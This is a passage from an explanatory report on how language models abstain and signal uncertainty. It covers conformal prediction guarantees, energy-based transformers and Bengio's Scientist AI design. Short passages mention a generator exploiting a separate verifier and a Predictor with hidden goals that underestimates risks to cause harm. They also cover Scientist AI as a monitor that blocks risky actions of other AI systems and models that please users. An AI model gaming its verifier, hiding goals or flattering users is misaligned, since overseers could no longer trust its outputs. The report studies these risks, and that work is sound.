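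A small change to the prompt removed most of the trained abstention. At a threshold of 75%, the model trained on two thresholds answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93%. The request for a short reply gave the model no new facts, so its earlier refusals cannot have depended only on what it knew. The model trained on four thresholds reacted the same way.

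A program outside the model can enforce the threshold exactly. Moon calibrated each model's P(True) score and released an answer only when the score was above the threshold. With this method, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The outside threshold scored clearly more points at 50%, but the difference was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds. It also required labelled answers for calibration and an extra query for each question. In another experiment that Moon cites, models trained separately for each penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty for errors was very high, so training may still be worthwhile when the penalty is fixed.

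### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

The selector for Qwen3-14B worked less well on a different set of questions. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated it on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to 500 questions from NQ-Open, which contains real questions that people typed into a search engine. It still ranked answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648), but its average score was −0.012, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

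The selector's confidence no longer matched its accuracy. At the 85% threshold, about 89% of its answers to TriviaQA were right, but only 66% of its answers to NQ-Open were. Strict grading may explain part of the difference, because the grading program accepted only listed wordings. A person partly reviewed the grading with help from ChatGPT and found 19 correct NQ-Open answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the average score to −0.004, too close to zero to show whether the selector did better or worse than always abstaining.

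Moon found a similar problem with outside thresholds. At the 75% level, a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects, released 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. A threshold calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still useful at the 50% level. Moving from easier to harder questions is therefore more dangerous, because the old calibration makes the system too confident. Statistical guarantees on abstention, which the next section covers, also depend on new questions resembling the old ones.

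All these tests use single questions with short answers, and both TriviaQA and NQ-Open consist of ordinary factual questions. Long conversations differ from these datasets much more than the datasets differ from each other. A reply may contain dozens of claims, only some of which the model should withhold, and an early error can become the basis for later answers. If a selector calibrated on one set of short questions is poorly calibrated on another, developers have little reason to assume, without testing, that it will be well calibrated in a long conversation.

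## A statistical guarantee on when to answer

A system can withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a cutoff. *Conformal prediction* chooses the cutoff so that errors stay below a set rate on average, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the method over several decades. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The assumptions about the data often don't hold for language models.

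### Choosing a cutoff from past questions

The method starts with 99 past multiple-choice questions whose right answers are known. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. For an allowed error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the method scores every option as 1 minus its probability and lists the options at or below the cutoff. The list will contain the right answer 90% of the time.

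If the cutoff is 0.85, the list includes every option with a probability of at least 15%, so a long list is a sign of doubt. If the model gives four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the list contains the first two. If it gives one option 97%, the list contains only that one.

The 90% comes from ranking the score of the new question's right answer together with the 99 old scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The right answer is on the list if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. The argument requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model's lists will be long.

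In general, with *n* past questions and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. If no scores are tied, the success rate is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 past questions, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Researchers in this field call the success rate "coverage", which is different from the share of questions that a system answers.

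### Removing doubtful claims

A model can word an open-ended answer in countless ways, so it cannot list all the options. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shortens the answer instead. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The paper's most effective score counts how many of five other answers to the same question support the claim. The system deletes claims that score below a cutoff and joins the rest into a new answer.

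For example, a model might answer "Who was Ada Lovelace?" with four claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept at a cutoff of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an English mathematician | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| She was the daughter of Lord Byron | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| She wrote about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine | 2 | Yes | No |
| She was born in 1812 | 1 | No (1815) | No |

To choose the cutoff, people check every claim in the 99 past answers. For each answer, they record the lowest cutoff that removes all its false claims. If the Lovelace answer were one of the 99, its recorded cutoff would be 2, because a cutoff of 1 would keep the wrong date. They use the 90th smallest recorded cutoff for new answers. By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims.

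Now suppose the cutoff is 3 and the Lovelace answer is new, so nobody has checked it. The system replies only that she was an English mathematician and the daughter of Lord Byron. This removes the wrong date, but also a true and important claim that got a low score.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections and checking the claims by hand. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims. One problem was to evaluate *i*⁵ + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1, and GPT-4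 wrongly answered 3*i*. The filter deleted the false step, *i*⁻²⁵ = *i*, and kept the correct values for the other two terms.

If the filter deletes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct because it contains nothing false. Suppose 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim. The 90% guarantee holds, but 10 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 17%, contain a false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measure accuracy on the non-empty answers alone. They found that filtering to a high standard often left too little information for the answer to be useful, even when the model had a reference text containing the answer.

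### Deciding whether to answer at all

Users mostly care how often the answers they receive are right. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee this rate. Their system gives each answer an uncertainty score and replies "I don't know" if the score is above a cutoff.

The developer chooses how often the system should answer. With 99 past questions and a target of 50%, the cutoff is the 50th smallest uncertainty score, and the system will answer a new question 50% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover correctness, so a model that was always wrong would also answer half the questions.

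A separate bound on correctness uses the precision calculation from the first section. Precision is the share of all answers that are right, times the chance that a right answer passes the cutoff, divided by the share of questions answered.

Suppose the model got 49 of the 99 past questions right, and 40 of those 49 answers pass the cutoff. By the argument about ranks, a new right answer will pass at least 40/50, or 80%, of the time. The system answers at most 51% of questions, allowing for the extra 1/(*n* + 1). The bound is therefore 0.80 × (49/99) / 0.51, or about 78%.

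The guarantee on correctness is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats 49/99 as the model's true accuracy, but that figure is only an estimate from 99 questions. If the true accuracy were 45%, which is plausible, the formula would give 71% instead of 78%. The developer also cannot directly set the share of correct answers to, say, 90%, and can raise it only by having the model answer fewer questions or by finding a better score.

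Xu and colleagues built a better score from the model's activations. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from other words, and an MLP block, which researchers think stores much of the model's factual knowledge. The method measures how much the MLP block contributes to the activations, how much it changes their direction, and whether they end up closer to the direction typical of right answers or of wrong ones. A small trained program combines these measurements with the model's token probabilities.

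When the system answered, it was right 75.0% of the time on average across six sets of questions, the best result of any method compared. The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other language models graded the answers.

With Gemma 3 4B, the new score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the question set. It did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy, which misses consistent errors, scored only 0.44 on that set. The new score's advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of questions, because the researchers used 80% of each set to build it and tested it on other questions from the same set.

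### An average, not a promise about one answer

A 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so the chance that a particular answer is right can be higher or lower. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the filtered answers are free of errors 99% of the time on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones. The average is 90%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets error-free answers 81% of the time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that the average can hide large differences of this kind.

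No method can guarantee 90% for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses proofs of this for numerical predictions, such as a patient's blood pressure. A method that guaranteed 90% for every patient would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A filter for language models would similarly have to delete almost everything.

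The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past questions. With 99 questions, an unlucky set can give a cutoff that is too lenient, and the developer will keep using it. If no scores are tied, the cutoff's long-run success rate will be between about 83% and 95% for 95% of such sets. More past questions narrow this range.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) extend the guarantee to each group of questions that the developer names in advance, by letting the cutoff depend on features of the question. They tested this on GPT-3.5 biographies, allowing up to three false claims in each. The error rate varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page under a single cutoff, but stayed close to the target when each group had its own. To achieve this, the filter deleted more claims about obscure people and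 fewer about famous ones.

On medical questions, the filter had to remove most claims to give a 90% guarantee that none of the remaining ones were false. It kept only 24% of the claims with a standard score and 39% with a score trained to keep as many as possible. Cherian and colleagues therefore also tried lowering the guarantee for each question until the filter could keep about 70% of the claims. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting almost all of its answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The lowered guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. They give the user more information but less assurance that it is correct, and a 50% guarantee is of little use for medical advice.

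Later methods try to preserve more of the answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models and uses separate cutoffs for groups. It keeps substantially more true claims than earlier conformal filters. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) chooses among complete answers instead of cutting pieces out of one. It scores each answer by multiplying the scores of its claims, so four claims that each score 0.9 give about 0.66. The system returns only answers that score above a cutoff, and otherwise abstains. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method met the same error targets as filtering and gave more useful answers. It helps most when claims depend on each other, because deleting one step of a calculation can make the rest useless.

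### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble past ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they don't, by choosing a cutoff using multiple-choice questions from one subject and applying it to questions from another. They did this with 16 open models, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half.

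Changing the model that writes the answers can have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on a multiple-choice exam with a target of 90%. They changed only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the model's numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. The lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the cutoff,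 but 63.9% on average when they differed, and 50.8% in the worst case.

The failures occurred mainly at low temperatures, which push probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the model favours a wrong option, a low temperature can make the right one too improbable to be included in the list. In other cases, the mismatch did little harm or raised the success rate, so a developer cannot predict the effect without testing.

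Choosing a separate cutoff for each setting and always using the most cautious one restores the guarantee for every setting tested, but it makes the lists longer. Chen and colleagues tried a similar precaution by adding false claims to the past answers as well as the new ones. Accuracy returned to the target when they added enough, but many more answers were empty. Accuracy still fell short if they added too few, and in practice a developer would not know how many to add.

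Lin and colleagues choose the cutoff by giving more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. A program measures the resemblance by comparing the two sets of questions, without needing answers to the new ones. The weighting raised the median success rate for all 16 models and helped most where the standard method had failed worst. The lists became modestly longer on average, and they grow further when few past questions are relevant.

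Weighting does not fully restore the guarantee. The success rate can still fall below 90%, and the size of the shortfall depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the new questions. A developer cannot measure the shortfall without knowing the right answers. The method also needs a batch of the new questions in advance to estimate how they differ from the old ones, and a chatbot has no such batch when it receives its first question on an unfamiliar subject.

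## Two proposed architectures: energy-based models and Scientist AI

Selectors, statistical cutoffs and proof checkers are added to a language model without changing how it produces answers. Two proposed designs would replace that process. An *energy-based model* learns to score answers, and finds one by adjusting a guess until its score stops improving. *Scientist AI*, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would answer questions by weighing several explanations of the evidence, so that disagreement among them shows up as uncertainty in its answer.

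### Finding an answer by improving its score

An energy-based model takes a question *x* and a proposed answer *y*, and gives them a number *E*(*x*, *y*), called the energy. A low energy means that the answer fits the question well. The model starts with a guess, often a random one, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

*y*ᵢ₊₁ = *y*ᵢ − α ∇*E*(*x*, *y*ᵢ).

Here ∇*E* is the slope of the energy as the answer changes, and α sets the size of each step. Developers use the same procedure, gradient descent, to adjust a neural network during training, but here it adjusts the answer while the network stays fixed.

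Suppose the question is "What is half of 6?" and the network has learned the energy (*y* − 3)². The slope is then 2(*y* − 3). With α = 0.25, each step halves the distance to the right answer:

| Step | Guess | Energy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.14 | −0.75 |

The network acts as the verifier, and the system generates an answer by repeatedly adjusting a candidate to lower the energy the network assigns to it. The search can stop when the energy levels off, or run longer on a harder question.

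In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained networks to learn the energy function from text. They hid the next token and started from a random guess. The guess was a list of probabilities for all possible tokens, which can change gradually, unlike a word. They took two or three steps to lower the guess's energy, compared the result with the real token, and adjusted the network so that the same search would end closer to that token.

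### Why Yann LeCun favours the approach

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has promoted energy-based models for many years. He objects that a language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the choice. An energy-based model can search for longer when the problem is harder.

LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. A model that scored whole answers could revise any part of a draft. But the calculation assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Current models often recover, and they write correct proofs much longer than 100 tokens.

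The argument is stronger for images and video. A language model can give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, but no model can list every possible next frame of a film. Turning energies into probabilities requires such a list, because

probability of *y* = *e*^(−*E*(*x*, *y*)) / (the sum of *e*^(−*E*) over all possible answers).

An energy-based model can skip the sum, since comparing two answers to the same question requires only their energies.

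Skipping the sum makes it harder to know how confident the model is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with energies of 1 and 3. The formula gives the lower-energy answer a probability of 88%. If both answers to another question have an energy of 1, each has a probability of 50%. An answer with an energy of 1 can therefore have a probability of 88% or 50%, depending on the alternatives, so a fixed energy limit would be a poor rule for deciding when to abstain.

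### What the experiments found

Gladstone and colleagues built their energy-based models from transformers, as developers do with ordinary language models. The models had between 6 million and about 800 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They could answer few test questions correctly, so the researchers mostly measured *perplexity* (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

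The energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as the amount of training text grew, but only slightly faster as total computation grew.

Longer searches improved perplexity by up to 29% on text unlike the training data. An ordinary transformer gained nothing from extra computation in this test, because running it again on the same token gives the same prediction. But leading language models use extra computation to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models tested had at most 49 million parameters, too few to benefit from doing this, so the test does not show an advantage over today's reasoning models.

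The search can use extra computation either to take more steps or to start from several guesses and keep the result with the lowest energy. On a test of matching brackets, more steps alone improved perplexity by 7.2%, while more steps and several guesses together improved it by 18.7%. Adding random noise to the steps made a search from one guess less effective but a search from several slightly more effective, because the model explored more possible answers. The benefit of choosing among five results rose from 4–8% to 10–14% as training continued, but Gladstone and colleagues saw this trend only on the bracket test.

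The results on unfamiliar data are more encouraging. The next table gives the perplexity of two models with the same training setup. The energy-based model was slightly worse on text like its training data but better on three of the four unfamiliar sets.

| Text | Ordinary transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 49.6 | 43.3 |
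| Reading comprehension | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary mathematics questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Matching brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model showed its clearest gain in removing noise from images, where it was compared with a diffusion transformer, a type of image model that removes noise in many small steps. At the noise level used in training, the energy-based model's average squared error was 14% lower. At twice that level, which neither model was trained on, its error was 57% lower, and it ran its network 3 times per image, compared with 300 for the diffusion transformer.

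The models did poorly when a question had many good answers. Hundreds of photographs could match the caption "giraffe with a long neck", and the models often produced a blurred mixture. Gladstone and colleagues think the training method shapes the energy into a single valley. If the right answers were 2 and 8, the valley's lowest point might be at 5, which is wrong.

### When a good score goes with a wrong answer

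In these text experiments, a low energy means that a token fits the preceding words, which is also what a high probability means in an ordinary language model. If the training text often called Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would have a low energy, and a longer search would only favor it more. The models also write one token at a time, so errors can accumulate as they do in ordinary language models.

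A wrong answer can also have a low energy by accident. Suppose the energy function for "half of 6" has two low points, 0.2 at 3 and 0.1 at 8. A search from 0 ends at 3, and a search from 10 ends at 8. A model that runs both searches and keeps the answer with the lower energy returns 8, although the search from 0 alone would have given the right answer.

Gladstone and colleagues observed this effect. In models with little training, choosing the best of ten results sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing the best of two, probably because a wider search was more likely to find a bad answer with low energy. With more training data, this happened less and the advantage of ten over two grew. This is encouraging, but the models were very small and were tested on text similar to their training data.

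Gladstone and colleagues argue that combining the generator and verifier in one network avoids the problem of a generator learning to exploit a separate verifier. But the search still favors answers that score well, and no independent component remains to reject those that are wrong. Gladstone and colleagues also suggest using an energy-based model to check the output of an ordinary language model, which would keep generation and verification separate.

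The paper says the models learn to "know what they don't know". The energy settled quickly at a low level for easy tokens such as "the" and stayed higher for hard ones such as "fox". It was also lower for a passage the model had probably seen in training than for a random passage from elsewhere. But a token can be hard to predict simply because many words could come next, even when the model is not missing any facts. The paper gives only examples and does not measure how well energy separates right answers from wrong ones, so it provides no basis for comparing energy with signals such as semantic entropy.

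### Scientist AI and competing explanations

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and its *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories. Guaranteed Safe AI also relies on a world model, but uses it to prove that actions are safe.

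Each theory gets a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

The weights add up to 1, so the probability of an answer is the weighted average of its probabilities under all the theories.

For example, suppose engineers have tested many bars of a new alloy, always above freezing, and 1% broke. One theory is that 1% of bars break at any temperature. Another is that 1% break above freezing, but the alloy turns brittle in the cold and 90% break at −20°C. Both fit the past tests equally well. If the second theory takes two more bits to write down, its weight is a quarter of the first's, so the first gets 80% and the second gets 20%.

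| Temperature | Constant theory (weight 80%) | Brittle theory (weight 20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 1% break | 1% break | 1% |
| −20°C | 1% break | 90% break | about 19% |

A system that kept only the best theory would predict 1% in both cases. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence, because a network that keeps only one of two equally good explanations fits the data as well as a network that keeps both. Scientist AI would instead learn to propose theories in proportion to their weights.

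The disagreement also shows what the system needs to find out. Testing one more bar at −20°C would nearly settle which theory is right. If the bar breaks, the weight of the brittle theory rises from 20% to 96%, and the predicted chance that the next bar breaks rises to 86%. If the bar survives, that chance falls to about 3%. If both theories had given a 19% chance of breaking, the test would teach the engineers little. The engineers can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from ordinary chance by comparing the theories' predictions, but not by looking at the final probability alone.

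The result depends on how the system measures simplicity. If the brittle theory took ten more bits to write down instead of two, its weight would be about 0.1% and the prediction at −20°C would be 1.1%. The engineers would get almost no warning, even with the same test results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language for describing theories is an important open question.

### Separating facts from claims

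*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more specific version of the design, in which a *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true and an *Explainer* proposes other statements that could help determine whether it is. In a hypothetical example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05.

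The Predictor would learn from data that separates facts from claims. Verified measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be a record that someone said something. If ten websites give the same date for a battle, the data would record ten statements without settling whether the date is right. The Explainer might propose that the date is correct, or that nine of the websites copied the tenth, in which case the ten statements are little better evidence than one.

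If this works, it would address an error that repeated sampling cannot detect. A language model trained on many repetitions of a false claim may repeat it every time, while the Predictor would have grounds to assign the claim a lower probability. But the 2026 paper sets out requirements for sorting the data, not a finished method. It also assumes that the Predictor can learn to judge truth in subjects where the data contains few verified facts, an assumption that Bengio and colleagues say experiments must test.

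The Predictor can answer directly or average over several explanations from the Explainer. Using more explanations lowers the chance of missing an important one. Suppose the Explainer draws theories of the alloy at random according to their weights. If it draws five, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing the brittle theory. If it draws 20, the chance is about 1%. These figures hold only if the Explainer has learned that the alloy could turn brittle.

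The system can also withhold an answer and return "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. Withholding an answer differs from saying "I don't know", because the system may withhold a high-confidence answer. The probability itself would normally reflect ignorance, although Bengio and colleagues also propose abstaining when the Predictor's approximation is too uncertain.

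### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to the article, Scientist AI will first be used to estimate whether other AI systems' actions could cause harm and to block those that are too risky.

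LawZero's published work so far includes descriptions of the design, a mathematical argument for its safety and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, described in LawZero's *Research*, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This suggests that language models can detect some changes in their own activity. The experiment did not show that they can detect a missing fact, and it did not test Scientist AI.

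The mathematical argument concerns hidden goals. A Predictor could be dangerous if it repeatedly underestimated risks in a way that helped to bring about a particular harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that *R* should be tiny because the harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. It does not measure either number for a real system.

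The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computation, which are the main concern when asking whether a system knows its own limits. The paper's separate argument for accuracy describes what happens as data and computation grow without limit, and leaves the corrections for real systems to later work.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

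### Cost

Both designs need more computation than an ordinary language model to produce comparable answers, at least at first. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that each search step in training takes about 3.3 times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the network must calculate how the slope itself changes and must process the guesses along with the text. Their main models used two steps, so training took about 6.7 times as much. They argue that energy-based models improve faster as they grow, and that people could save long searches for problems that justify the extra computation, such as an open mathematical conjecture. They accept that a single pass through an ordinary network is enough for many everyday uses.

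The exact calculation is impossible for Scientist AI because it would require averaging over every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to approximate the average, so that most of the computation happens before anyone asks a question. They also expect the system to need less real data, because a good theory can generate as many practice examples as the available computing power allows. They compare this with Go, a board game whose rules fit on a page. A program can use those rules to create millions of practice games, although playing well requires a large network.

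This reply is reasonable where the theory is already known, as in Go. In the alloy example, each theory could generate millions of imaginary tests at −20°C, but only a real test at that temperature could show which theory is right.

Limited computation could also distort the weights. The equations of quantum physics describe molecules accurately, but using them to predict the behaviour of a large molecule takes too much calculation. An approximate system may therefore underestimate how well the equations fit the data and give more weight to a simpler chemical theory. Bengio and colleagues regard this as useful, because scientists make the same choice. But the simpler theory may fail outside the conditions for which it was developed, and the system may miss the failure because it gives the more accurate theory too little weight.

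### Explanations that nobody proposed

Disagreement among theories reveals uncertainty only if the system has generated the right theories. If the world model never generated the theory that the alloy could turn brittle, it would predict a 1% chance of breaking at −20°C, with no sign of uncertainty. The same would happen if it generated many theories that were all wrong in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no search can guarantee finding every good theory. They compare it to looking for all the world's mountains blind, with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess where other mountains might be from those already found, but can't rule out having missed one. Their main precaution is to give the system all existing scientific theories, so that the search at least covers them. They also suggest a safety margin for errors in the calculation, which helps if the system has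 the right theory but has estimated its weight badly. For a theory that nobody has thought of, developers have little basis for deciding how large the margin should be.

Human scientists have the same limitation, so it is no reason to reject the design, but it does restrict what the design can guarantee. Scientist AI could show when its theories disagree, which would be an improvement on a model that keeps only one theory. Agreement among them would not prove that nothing was missing.

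Energy-based models similarly depend on which answers they search. A search that starts near one low-energy answer may never reach a better one elsewhere. Starting from more guesses or adding noise reduces this risk, but neither helps if the network has learned to give the right answer a high energy, because a wider search would then reject it more reliably.

### Evidence at the scale of current models

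Gladstone and colleagues estimate that leading models are about 1,000 times larger than theirs and trained on about 1,000 times as much data. They expect energy-based models to do much better at that scale if the trends continue. This is possible, but the trends come from models too small to reason in writing. Training also became unstable when the researchers tried more than two or three search steps. Larger models might need a different training method, which could change both the cost and the rate of improvement.

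There is even less evidence for Scientist AI as a complete system. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, researchers had used its methods for generating and weighing theories only in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for small networks to write. Bengio and colleagues reply that language models already contain many examples of how people explain things, so they may be good at proposing theories. They also plan to first adapt a leading model to propose explanations and estimate risks, and then train a complete system from scratch. That would allow tests at a realistic scale sooner, but the adapted model could keep the tendency to imitate people and please users that the full design is meant to avoid.

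A useful test of either design would include both questions it can answer and questions its training data cannot settle. For Scientist AI, researchers could remove a known theory from the data, such as the idea that cold can make a material brittle, and see whether the system proposes the theory, reports uncertainty or gives a confident wrong answer.
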